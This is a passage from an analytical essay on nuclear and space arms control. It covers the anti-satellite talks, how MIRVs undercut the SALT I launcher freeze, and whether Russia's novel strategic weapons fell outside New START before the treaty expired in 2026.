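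The forms of monitoring also mostly fit. Where a technology was distinguishable but in wide use, states either relied on unilateral monitoring alone, as in the naval treaties, or limited inspections. Under the Korean Armistice, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the INF Treaty's inspections ended after a set period. States accepted more inspection for nuclear technology. A US official noted in 1967 that intelligence could often locate a nuclear facility but usually could not tell what went on inside without inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore opened civilian nuclear plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

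The counts support distinguishability much better than integration. Among distinguishable technologies, wide use never prevented an agreement. Among indistinguishable ones, states reached agreements in three of six episodes where the technology had few uses and one of five where it had many. That gap depends on the decision to classify chemical technology and modern biotechnology differently. Both are graded as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones, yet Vaynman and Volpe place only biotechnology in the dead zone. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have intrusive inspections. But if chemical technology were moved into the dead zone, the results would be two of five for few uses and two of six for many, and integration would make almost no difference. Moving biotechnology out of the dead zone instead would widen the gap, but it would leave unexplained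 why states accepted inspections for chemical technology and not for biotechnology.

There are also fewer successes than there appear to be, because one treaty can account for several. The CFE Treaty alone covers four of the 24 technologies: armoured vehicles, artillery, aircraft and helicopters. The predictions of "modest" prospects are hard to refute, because Vaynman and Volpe count both the failure to freeze missiles in 1964 and the success of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as strong support for the same hypothesis.

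### The anti-satellite talks

The best-documented failure in the dead zone is the superpowers' attempt to limit anti-satellite weapons. Space technology was easy to limit at first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections, because American officials believed they could use their own intelligence to distinguish armed satellites from scientific ones. At the time, satellites had only a few uses, mainly surveillance and research.

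Both properties changed during the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation, surveillance and targeting, and companies began to sell satellite services to shipping firms and surveyors. An inspector looking for hidden weapons would therefore see much more valuable information than before.

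In 1978 the Carter administration opened talks aimed at a verifiable ban on anti-satellite capabilities. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the US Space Shuttle, which the Soviets feared could attack their satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans refused, saying they would never use the shuttle as a weapon, but struggled to offer the Soviets a way to verify this. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that such disputes had stalled the talks well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

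Diplomatic records from that spring show other obstacles. In March, US Secretary of State Vance wrote in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1979) that he thought an initial agreement was possible by the June summit. He identified two Soviet concerns: that Washington might claim protection for a satellite China was using, and whether the agreement would protect "illegal" satellites, such as those that broadcast directly into other countries. According to *Telegram From the Department of State* (1979), the delegations were working on a joint draft by 17 May, and Vance told the Soviet ambassador that the hardest remaining issue might be what Moscow called "hostile acts".

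In *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria*, the American negotiator Buchheim (1979) recorded the argument over that phrase. His Soviet counterpart, Khlestov, wanted each side to keep the right to damage, destroy or divert a satellite that was committing a hostile act. Khlestov argued that withdrawing from the agreement would take weeks or months, while a state might have only minutes or hours to respond. Buchheim answered that the exception would legitimise the acts the agreement was meant to ban. He also doubted that a dangerous satellite could appear without warning, because the United States would know that the Soviet Union was building it. He was defending a negotiating position, but his confidence fits poorly with the claim that neither side could tell what the other's satellites were for.

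By then the two sides were drafting a ban on attacks against satellites, which was narrower than a ban on anti-satellite capabilities. Attacks are easier to observe than hidden capabilities. An American framework in the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* would even have allowed both sides to keep testing electronic weapons against satellites. Verification problems therefore better explain why a comprehensive ban was out of reach than why the narrower agreement failed.

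In August 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning all weapons in space. In *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, a memorandum for the US National Security Council, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the shuttle Columbia's performance may have prompted the offer. The Reagan administration rejected limits on anti-satellite weapons, and its 1984 report to Congress described both problems the theory identifies. The report called a comprehensive ban impossible to verify, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might help, it said, but the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk".

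President Reagan's covering letter, which the Reagan Library (1984) reproduces, listed verification as only one of three difficulties, along with the variety of threats to American satellites and the danger from Soviet satellites used for targeting and reconnaissance. The University of Oslo's *Mutually Assured Surveillance at Risk* reports that the historian Aaron Bateman, using declassified documents, concludes that Reagan rejected limits primarily because they might affect the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles. Carter had pursued limits on much the same technology a few years earlier, so the change in American policy owed more to politics than to the technology itself.

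Vaynman and Volpe do not deny that politics matters, and they suggest it may matter most where technology poses few obstacles. But because they assume all else is equal in order to isolate the effect of technology, they cannot measure how often politics would have prevented an agreement anyway. Their categories also miss an overlap between two military uses. Several missile defence technologies also work against satellites (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), so a state developing missile defences has a reason to refuse limits even if every civilian satellite is easy to identify.

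### When a technology changes category

Space technology, biotechnology and drones all moved into the dead zone over time. Until about 2006, military drones were easy to distinguish and had few civilian uses. Companies then competed to build small unarmed drones, which became cheap enough for armies, farmers and film crews to buy. A state checking a limit on armed drones could once have looked for recognisably military aircraft. Now it would have to inspect commercial drones and the factories that make them, and its rival would have more to lose from those inspections. A limit can therefore become unworkable without any change in its wording, even if neither side cheats.

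A weapon can also become harder to monitor by getting smaller or more mobile. Tanks are easy to tell apart from civilian vehicles, but tanks and combat aircraft are easy to hide, and the CFE Treaty needed inspections to count them. Vaynman and Volpe treat this problem as separate from dual use.

Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 it could easily tell them apart, because space rockets had grown larger and missiles had gone into silos. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this distinction made the SALT I limits possible without inspections, whereas Coe and Vaynman stressed better satellites. Both explanations can be true, because satellites had to photograph the silos. But the two changes came within a few years of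 each other, and it is impossible to tell from one case how much each contributed.

The evidence that such changes destroy existing agreements is weaker than the evidence that they prevent new ones. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, stayed in force after satellites became hard to distinguish, but the superpowers failed to add limits on anti-satellite weapons.

### New sensors and old secrets

Monitoring technology changes as well. Small satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis can reveal activity that once took an inspector on the ground to detect. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* summarises a paper by Vaynman that examines whether these tools make cooperation easier. She is concerned that better monitoring may also increase insecurity.

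Gottemoeller (2021) warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* that new sensors and large-scale data analysis may make mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable to detection, leaving states unable to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear first strike. A system that could reliably count a rival's mobile missiles for a treaty might also locate them for an attack.

Whether a new sensor helps an agreement depends partly on whether it needs the monitored state's cooperation. A satellite passes overhead with or without a treaty, so signing one doesn't expose the state to any more satellite observation. A sensor inside a missile base gives the rival information it could not otherwise get, and better analysis makes that information more useful.

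Stored data is a further risk, because a rival can analyse it again later with better tools. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes how this can start a self-reinforcing cycle in which a state that fears what its data will reveal provides less, its rival becomes less certain of compliance, and the rival then asks for more access. The inspected state needs what Vaynman calls "demonstrable control" over the information collected. Daley would build that control into the monitoring, so that the inspected state can check what leaves the site and the rival learns as little as possible beyond whether the state has complied. The scanner at the INF factory gate partly achieved this.

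## How does a new weapon make an existing limit obsolete?

Good monitoring cannot make a limit effective if the limit applies to the wrong thing. Satellites could check the 1972 freeze on launchers, and both superpowers observed it, but they still added thousands of warheads.

New weapons can undermine a limit in at least five ways.

| What happens | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement inside a limit | The number of counted units stays the same, but each one can do more | Several warheads on one missile |
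| Substitution into an unlimited category | Construction shifts to another weapon that does much the same job | Cruisers, after the 1922 limits on battleships |
| A weapon that fits no definition | Reading the treaty does not settle whether the weapon counts | Some of Russia's newest strategic weapons, arguably |
| A weapon that defeats monitoring | The rule plainly covers the weapon, but the other side cannot count it | Missiles on mobile launchers |
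| A weapon that upsets the bargain | Both sides comply and can prove it, but one of them would no longer sign | Missile defences that could blunt retaliation |

A single weapon can undermine a limit in several ways. MIRVs multiplied the warheads on each launcher that the limit counted. They also made monitoring harder because American intelligence could detect their test flights but could not tell a deployed missile with several warheads from one with a single warhead. And they made silos easier to destroy, although the United States wanted the arms talks to make retaliatory forces safer.

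An improvement to a weapon can make a limit obsolete when it adds to what the limit was meant to restrain. Improvement alone does not, because most treaties allow some modernisation.

### What the 1972 agreement froze

The Interim Agreement was a holding action, according to the official commentary accompanying the text in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). It froze fixed ICBM launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union, and it capped missile launchers on submarines. The United States could go from 656 submarine launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, but only by scrapping an older launcher for each one added. Both countries could put better missiles in their existing launchers.

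The limits on the size of silos and missiles were loose. Neither side could enlarge its silos "significantly", which the delegations took to mean by more than 10 to 15 percent. Making a silo 15 percent wider and deeper would increase its volume by about half. The delegations never agreed on what made a missile "heavy", so the United States announced its own definition. It also wanted to ban mobile ICBMs because they would be hard to verify. The Soviet Union replied that a freeze should not apply to weapons neither side had. Six days before the signing, the Americans dropped the demand and declared that they would consider any deployment of mobile ICBMs inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

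The agreement also left out bombers, as Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reported. In 1974 the two sides agreed to bring bombers under a common ceiling, but they then disagreed about what counted toward it. According to Kieninger's (2016) *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history based on American records, the Soviet Union insisted that its Backfire bomber was not a strategic weapon. The Americans did not want each cruise missile to count as a launcher. These disputes held up SALT II for years.

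### How the warheads multiplied

Suppose a treaty limits a country to 1,000 launchers, and each launcher holds a missile with one warhead. If the country replaces every missile with one that carries three warheads, it will have 3,000 warheads, but an inspector who counted only launchers would report no change.

The first ten Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, entered service in June 1970. The first submarine armed with Poseidon missiles, which could each carry up to 14 warheads, went on patrol in March 1971. The United States was deploying MIRVs more than a year before it signed the Interim Agreement. By 1978 MIRVs had added about 5,000 warheads to the American arsenal without any increase in the planned number of launchers, according to a chapter by the Russian analysts Arbatov and Dvorkin in *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016), edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason. The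 Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974.

The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the US Defense Department's estimates of strategic warheads, which include bombs on aircraft.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1974 | 7,650 | 2,500 |
| Mid-1976 | 8,900 | 3,500 |
| January 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 |
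| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, Norris and Cochran (1997) give higher totals for both countries. They suggest that the Pentagon understated its own bomber weapons because the true number would have revealed too much about its war plans. Nobody in the West knew how many warheads each Soviet missile carried, so Norris and Cochran used either the most it could carry or the number treaty rules assigned it.

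### What the extra warheads could threaten

The number of warheads per missile also affects whether a country gains by striking first. One warhead might not destroy a hardened silo, so an attacker might aim two at each. If it had 1,000 single-warhead missiles, it would use them all on 500 silos, and a victim with 1,000 silos would still have at least 500 missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* describes this as the reason neither side wanted to strike first in the 1960s.

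If each missile carries ten warheads and the attacker aims two at each silo, one missile can threaten five silos. An attacker with 1,000 missiles can then cover all 1,000 enemy silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

Two warheads aimed at a silo may still fail to destroy it. If each warhead has a 70 percent chance of success and the chances are independent, two warheads have a 91 percent chance, and about 90 of the 1,000 silos survive. At 50 percent per warhead, about 250 survive. The first warhead's explosion may also disable the second, which would reduce the attacker's chances further. MIRVs became a serious threat to silos only as missiles grew more accurate, and the Interim Agreement did not limit accuracy either.

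### Why there was no ban on MIRVs

The United States developed MIRVs in the 1960s mainly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences, and first flight-tested them on 16 August 1968. President Johnson hoped to open arms talks that autumn, but the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia, days after the test, prevented them. By the time President Nixon's delegation met the Soviets in Helsinki in November 1969, the United States had been testing MIRVs for more than a year.

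The delay mattered because each side could have verified a ban on testing by itself, using satellites and radar to detect test flights. Once a country had finished its tests, however, only inspectors could establish how many warheads its deployed missiles carried. The United States had conducted seven tests of MIRVs on Minuteman missiles by June 1969 and had scheduled 21 more for the following year.

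Gerard Smith, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the delegation, proposed to "stop where we are" by freezing launchers and banning MIRVs and missile defences. His agency calculated that 400 of the largest Soviet missiles, with eight warheads each, could one day aim 3,200 warheads at American silos. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to put the proposal to the Soviets.

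In April 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs but not on producing them, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. Neither side could accept the other's proposal. The American version would have stopped the Soviets before their first test, while the United States, which had nearly finished testing, could have kept making MIRVs. The Soviet version would have let the Soviets catch up on testing.

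Kieninger concludes that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, added the inspections to make sure Moscow would refuse the offer. Arbatov and Dvorkin report that the Kremlin saw the offer as a ruse, but they also note that inspectors would have learned secrets about Soviet warheads and the upper stages of missiles. The Soviets therefore did face a trade-off between transparency and security, though it also suited an American administration that did not want a ban. Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors.

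It is unknown whether Moscow would have accepted a better offer. The Soviet delegation did not raise MIRVs at Helsinki either. According to a retrospective judgement quoted by Krepon (2016), the refusal to ban MIRVs was the key decision of SALT I, but it is doubtful that Nixon and Kissinger could have forced both a ban and a sharp limit on missile defences through the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

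The administration changed its mind about limits once the Soviet programme was under way. In May 1973 Kissinger proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles, although the United States already had them on its own missiles. Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, refused, and Kissinger later admitted in private that the American position was so cynical that it embarrassed him. In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Ford agreed that each side could have 1,320 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. This ceiling was too high to undo the problem, since the American programme of the 1970s came to only 1,046 launchers, made up of 550 Minuteman IIIs and 16 launchers on each of 31 submarines.

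### The "window of vulnerability"

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union was deploying large, increasingly accurate land-based missiles with MIRVs, and many Americans feared a coming "window of vulnerability" in which these missiles could destroy American silos. The Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group that opposed SALT II, warned that 90 percent of the Minuteman force would be vulnerable well before the mid-1980s. Paul Nitze, a former member of the SALT delegation and a leading influence on the group, described a scenario in which the Soviets would destroy the silos and then threaten to strike American cities if the United States retaliated with its submarines and bombers.

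The scenario required an American president to give in while still holding thousands of warheads at sea. In 1977 a Carter administration review found that an attack on the silos would leave the Soviet Union worse off in remaining missiles and warheads. The administration nevertheless came to regard the silos' vulnerability as unacceptable. Arbatov and Dvorkin attribute the change to new intelligence about Soviet accuracy, the public campaign, and a wish to put pressure on Moscow in the SALT II talks.

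The proposed solution was the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. One plan would have moved 200 of them among 4,500 shelters, so an attacker would have needed 9,000 warheads, two per shelter, to be sure of targeting every missile. Successive plans of this kind failed because they were expensive and technically difficult. In 1983 a presidential commission recommended putting 100 MXs in existing Minuteman silos, whose vulnerability had prompted the search for a solution. It also proposed a small mobile missile with a single warhead. The air force eventually deployed 50 MXs. According to Peterson (2016), in *The Second Coming of MIRVs*, the Obama administration decades later reduced Minuteman missiles to one warhead each to lessen the incentive to strike first.

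### Did technology outrun the treaty?

Arbatov and Dvorkin emphasise the momentum of the technology. In November 1965, four years before the talks began, the Pentagon decided to put MIRVs on its submarine missiles. The few officials involved regarded this as a purely technical step. Each side then reacted to the other's weapons. On this view, diplomacy started too late and moved too slowly to catch up with the technology.

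Kieninger puts more weight on choice. Nixon and Kissinger knew about MIRVs, heard the case for a ban from their own negotiator, and left MIRVs unrestricted because they expected to win a competition in technology. Other evidence supports him. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, defended the unequal launcher limits in a letter to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Haig noted that the American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads against 3,700 Soviet ones. Green and Long, two American scholars who also contributed to *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, similarly describe the freedom to deploy MIRVs as America's compensation for the larger number of Soviet launchers.

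In 1972, the delegations initialled a statement that missile-defence interceptors must not carry more than one independently guided warhead, but they left offensive missiles free to carry several.

Comparing what the negotiators knew with what they wrote can distinguish an unforeseen gap from a deliberate one. A gap is probably unforeseen if no party had tested or budgeted for the weapon and it does not appear in the negotiating records. It is probably deliberate if a party was already building the weapon, someone had proposed a limit, and officials expected to benefit from leaving that limit out. MIRVs meet all three conditions for a deliberate gap. Mobile ICBMs are a mixed case, since both sides knew about the gap but only the Soviet Union wanted to keep it.

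Governments can still misjudge the consequences of a gap they deliberately leave in an agreement. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last through the agreement's five years even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. He was right by the Pentagon's figures, which gave the United States 8,400 warheads to the Soviets' 3,300 in September 1977. But the safety of American silos depended less on these totals than on how many accurate warheads the Soviets could put on their larger land-based missiles. By March 1973 Kissinger was warning that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would create "an unbelievable strategic problem", much as Smith's agency had predicted in 1969.

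MIRVs are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that new technology destroys agreements. They made the launcher limits less useful, but at least one government had signed partly because those limits did not cover MIRVs. *The Purposes of Arms Control* would call this seeking advantage. The Nixon administration might have refused a treaty that restricted MIRVs as well.

### How limits steer research

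In 1969 Smith warned his colleagues that leaving some weapons unlimited would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". A state that cannot buy more launchers can get more from its missile force only by improving what each launcher carries, so it shifts money and engineers to warheads and guidance.

The American MIRV programme began years before the Interim Agreement, and the United States had stopped adding ICBM launchers in the late 1960s without a treaty. Green and Long claim only that the launcher limits gave MIRV programmes added impetus.

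Domestic bargaining can have the same effect. Governments often need their armed forces to endorse a treaty, and the armed forces can ask for new weapons in return. Kissinger said the American military stopped complaining about SALT once it realised the talks could bring it a bigger establishment, including the new Trident submarine. In 1979 the Joint Chiefs endorsed SALT II a week after the government announced it would buy the MX missile.

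Negotiators can also deliberately steer an arms competition. The Interim Agreement let each side replace old land-based launchers with new ones on submarines, which are harder to find and so less tempting to attack. But it did not limit the warheads on submarine missiles either, and a Poseidon could carry more than four times as many warheads as a land-based Minuteman III.

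## Did Russia's new strategic weapons escape New START?

On 1 March 2018, President Vladimir Putin used his annual address to parliament to present new nuclear weapons, which he described as an answer to American missile defences. They included a heavy missile, a gliding warhead, an air-launched ballistic missile, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. In Washington, opponents of extending New START cited the speech, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019). If most of these weapons fell outside the treaty and that helped to end it, New START would be a strong example of technology outpacing an agreement's definitions.

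### What the treaty counted

New START limited "strategic offensive arms" to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers. The treaty never defines that term, but it does define the three kinds of weapon it limits. An ICBM is "a land-based ballistic missile with a range in excess of 5,500 kilometers". A submarine-launched ballistic missile has a range above 600 kilometres and is of a type that has been "contained in, or launched from, a submarine" at least once. A bomber is heavy if "its range is greater than 8,000 kilometers" or if it carries nuclear cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. A weapon that met none of these definitions did not count toward the limits, and neither did its warheads.

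Conventional warheads on missiles also counted towards the 1,550-warhead limit. Each heavy bomber counted as only one warhead. The State Department told the Senate in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* that neither side kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so counting actual loads would have given a total of zero. Bombers are also too slow for a surprise first strike, so the negotiators saw little harm in undercounting their weapons.

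The State Department also distinguished new types of weapon from new kinds. A new type fits one of the treaty's definitions but differs from earlier missiles in some measurable way, such as a first stage more than 3 percent wider. The treaty covered new types automatically. A new kind has strategic range but fits none of the definitions. Under Article V, either party could raise "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" in the joint commission. The State Department told the Senate that this clause was only for emphasis, since either party could raise any concern there anyway.

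The United States had its own interest in a weak clause because it wanted to keep the option of deploying long-range weapons with conventional warheads. American negotiators stated that they would not regard such weapons as new kinds of strategic offensive arms. If Russia disagreed, the United States would have to try to settle the matter in the commission, but it could deploy the weapons in the meantime. Article V did not require a delay for nuclear weapons either.

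### The five weapons

Sarmat is a silo-based ICBM that replaces the Soviet-era SS-18, which New START lists under its Russian name, RS-20. It is plainly a new type of ICBM rather than a new kind of weapon. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Launches updates* describes it mainly as a way for Russia to keep a fleet of heavy ICBMs, not as a strategic rupture. Russia declared the SS-18 with ten warheads, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile*. A Sarmat with ten warheads would have counted the same way, as one missile and ten warheads, so replacing the old missiles one for one would have left the totals unchanged. Putin says Sarmat can fly more than 35,000 kilometres on a suborbital path. The missile would still meet the treaty's definition of a ballistic missile, because most of that path would be ballistic.

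Sarmat never entered service while the treaty was in force. After its first successful flight in April 2022, at least three attempts failed before the end of 2025. The second success came on 12 May 2026, three months after the treaty expired and eight years after Russia first planned to introduce the missile, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). The commander of Russia's missile forces then told Putin that the first regiment could deploy at Uzhur, in Siberia, by the end of the year (The Moscow Times, *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026*, 2026). A satellite photograph from June shows a loading vehicle and a crane beside a silo there. Analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies think crews may already have installed a missile, but the photograph does not show one (Shoaib, *Satellite photos reveal Russia's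 "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, 2026).

Avangard is a glide vehicle that an ICBM carries aloft and releases, after which it manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere towards its target. Russia treated it as covered by New START, although it could have argued that a missile carrying a glider is not ballistic for most of its flight and so falls outside the treaty's definition. It mounted the first Avangards on old SS-19 missiles, which the treaty already listed, so each one counted as one missile and one warhead under the limits. Russia showed the system to American inspectors in November 2019 and declared the first regiment operational the next month. A missile designed only to launch gliders would have been harder to classify under the treaty.

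Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched in flight from a modified MiG-31 fighter, narrowly escaped the treaty. It is not launched from land or a submarine, and the MiG-31 lacks a heavy bomber's range. The aircraft would still have counted as a heavy bomber if Russia had armed it with a long-range nuclear cruise missile, but Kinzhal is ballistic. The drafters knew of such weapons because START I had banned long-range ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, but the simpler New START omitted the ban. Russia had reportedly adapted ten MiG-31s by the time RFE/RL's *Here's What We Know* appeared, and it has fired conventionally armed Kinzhals at Ukraine since 2022.

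Burevestnik is a ground-launched cruise missile with a nuclear engine, which is meant to give it almost unlimited range. It could reach the United States, but it fell outside New START's definitions because it is neither a ballistic missile nor carried by a bomber. The INF Treaty did not ban it either, because that ban covered ground-launched missiles only with ranges up to 5,500 kilometres. Putin announced a successful test in October 2023, though many Western experts had doubted the project (Associated Press, *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says*, 2023). In August 2026 aircraft and ships gathered near the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, apparently to monitor further launches (Nilsen, *Россия готовится к новому сезону испытаний «Буревестника»*, 2026).

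Russia's Poseidon is an unmanned nuclear-powered torpedo, about 20 metres long, with a nuclear warhead that could destroy a coastal city or a group of ships. Submarines launch it, but it is not a ballistic missile, so New START's submarine rule did not cover it. Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. The Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry Poseidons, was on sea trials in the White Sea by August 2026, according to *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026). Russian experts expect the first Poseidons to go on patrol before 2030, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Izvestia cited by the Chinese article *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026).

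| Weapon | What it is | Did New START cover it? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Heavy ICBM in a silo | Yes, as a new type of ICBM | Two successful flights; first deployment due, possibly under way |
| Avangard | Glide vehicle on an ICBM | Yes, through the missile that carries it | In service since December 2019 |
| Kinzhal | Ballistic missile on a fighter | No: not launched from land or a submarine, and its aircraft is not a heavy bomber | In service |
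| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered cruise missile | No: not ballistic, and no bomber carries it | In testing |
| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered torpedo | No: not a ballistic missile | In testing; its submarine is on sea trials |

The two governments largely agreed on this reading. In 2019 Russian officials accepted that the treaty covered Sarmat and Avangard but maintained that it did not cover the other three, so limiting those would have required an amendment. American officials also treated Sarmat and Avangard as covered, but complained that a treaty on strategic weapons ought to include the other three.

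In practice, the new weapons did not let Russia evade New START's limits. Kinzhal was the only one of the three uncovered weapons in service before the treaty expired, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* classes it among short-range systems that strategic treaties traditionally leave out. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2019 that Russia was unlikely to deploy Poseidon or Burevestnik during the treaty's lifetime, even with an extension, and this proved correct. Russia also had little room to add weapons that the treaty covered. In July 2019 it had 1,461 counted warheads, 89 below the limit, so nine additional Sarmats with ten warheads each would have put it over.

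These gaps also differ from the one the United States deliberately left for MIRVs in 1972, because nobody had yet fielded the new weapons when New START was negotiated. The idea of a giant nuclear torpedo, however, goes back to the 1950s. The negotiators foresaw that some future weapon would fit none of the treaty's definitions, and they provided a right to discuss such a weapon instead of setting a limit on it.

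### The warheads New START never counted

New START had a much larger gap, unrelated to new technology, because it did not limit shorter-range nuclear weapons or warheads in storage. If Russia took a warhead off an ICBM and stored it, the warhead no longer counted toward the treaty's limit. Russia has about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile and the United States about 3,700, according to CISAC's *What comes after New START?*, so the ceiling of 1,550 applied to well under half of either arsenal. American government estimates put Russia's shorter-range warheads at between 1,000 and 2,000, while the United States has about 200.

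Both sides knew about this gap when they signed. The State Department told the Senate in 2010 that the next negotiations should cover shorter-range and stored warheads. The Obama administration later proposed such talks, but Russia refused. Russian officials see these weapons as offsetting U.S. and NATO conventional forces, particularly long-range precision missiles. An agreement would therefore probably require the United States to discuss weapons it does not want to limit.

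In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to use New START's approaching expiry to close the gap. It offered a short extension if Russia would freeze all its nuclear warheads and accept new monitoring. Russia agreed to a one-year freeze but rejected the monitoring. New START's inspectors counted warheads on missiles at declared bases. Counting every warhead would mean letting inspectors into storage bunkers as well, so the trade-off between transparency and security is likely to be worse for a treaty covering all warheads.

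### How the treaty ended

Inspections stopped long before the treaty ended. The two governments suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021, Presidents Biden and Putin extended the treaty for five years. In August 2022, six months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspections resume, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American bases.

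On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he required the United States to stop supporting Ukraine before Russia would return, and he wanted future talks to include Britain and France. After Russia stopped sending data, the United States withheld its own.

Russia had promised to keep to the numerical limits, and the United States found no large-scale Russian activity above them. But it judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Without inspectors to count the warheads on missiles, American officials relied on their own monitoring and could not confirm or rule out a small excess.

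On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to restore inspections or data exchanges. President Trump told a reporter that the proposal sounded like a good idea, but the Russian foreign ministry said on 4 February 2026 that it had received no formal reply (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In the treaty's last days, American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement.

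New START expired on 5 February. That day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that Russia's lead in shorter-range weapons was an "intolerable disadvantage". His two priorities for future talks were to take account of all Russian nuclear weapons, "both novel and existing strategic systems", and to address China's build-up.

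The limits then remained only as a Russian promise. Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within them as long as the United States did. RFE/RL's *New START* reports that an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said on 17 February that he knew of no informal agreement to observe them. RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026) reports that on 20 November, a day after the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect nuclear arms control talks to resume.

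### How much the new weapons contributed

The order of events suggests that the new weapons were not a main cause of the treaty's end. Putin presented them in 2018, and the United States extended the treaty in 2021 without securing limits on Kinzhal, Burevestnik or Poseidon because it thought the treaty worth keeping despite this gap. By 2026 the treaty's terms allowed no further extension, so any explanation of its end must address why nobody negotiated a successor and why Washington let Putin's one-year offer lapse.

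The war in Ukraine best explains the loss of monitoring. Russia tied its suspension to American support for Ukraine, and Ryabkov complained in 2023 that Washington wanted to discuss nuclear weapons in isolation while ignoring Russia's other concerns. He repeated the point two days before the treaty expired, saying talks would require far-reaching changes in American policy towards Russia as a whole. Russia had an interest in blaming the United States, but its conduct was consistent with these public statements.

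The war explains the lapse of the numerical limits less well. In September 2025, while the fighting continued, Russia offered to keep the limits for another year, and the United States did not accept. The lack of inspections gave American sceptics a reason to hesitate, since the United States would have had to rely on the same unilateral monitoring that had left doubts about Russian compliance in 2024. But the administration's stated objections were mostly about what the limits left out. Another year of them would not have constrained Russia's shorter-range warheads or China, and it would have restricted the American response to both.

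It is unclear how much Trump himself cared about including China. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that Chinese participation would be appropriate, but that he would make a deal with Russia without it. His officials put more weight on China. After New START expired, Yeaw said that Washington had proposed multilateral talks, and China had already refused to join disarmament negotiations.

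DiNanno mentioned the novel weapons, but as part of a broader complaint about uncounted Russian warheads. If Russia had never built the new weapons, he could have made nearly the same speech, and Russia would still have suspended the treaty over Ukraine. The weapons gave the treaty's American critics another argument and made its coverage look dated, but they probably did not change the outcome.

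Older missiles also matter more than the new weapons to how fast the arsenals could now grow. Russia reduced the number of warheads on some existing missiles to stay within New START. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that it could put about 400 more on its ICBMs and 200 to 300 more on its submarines. The United States could add about 400 to its ICBMs and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. New START's definitions fully covered the missiles that both countries would use.

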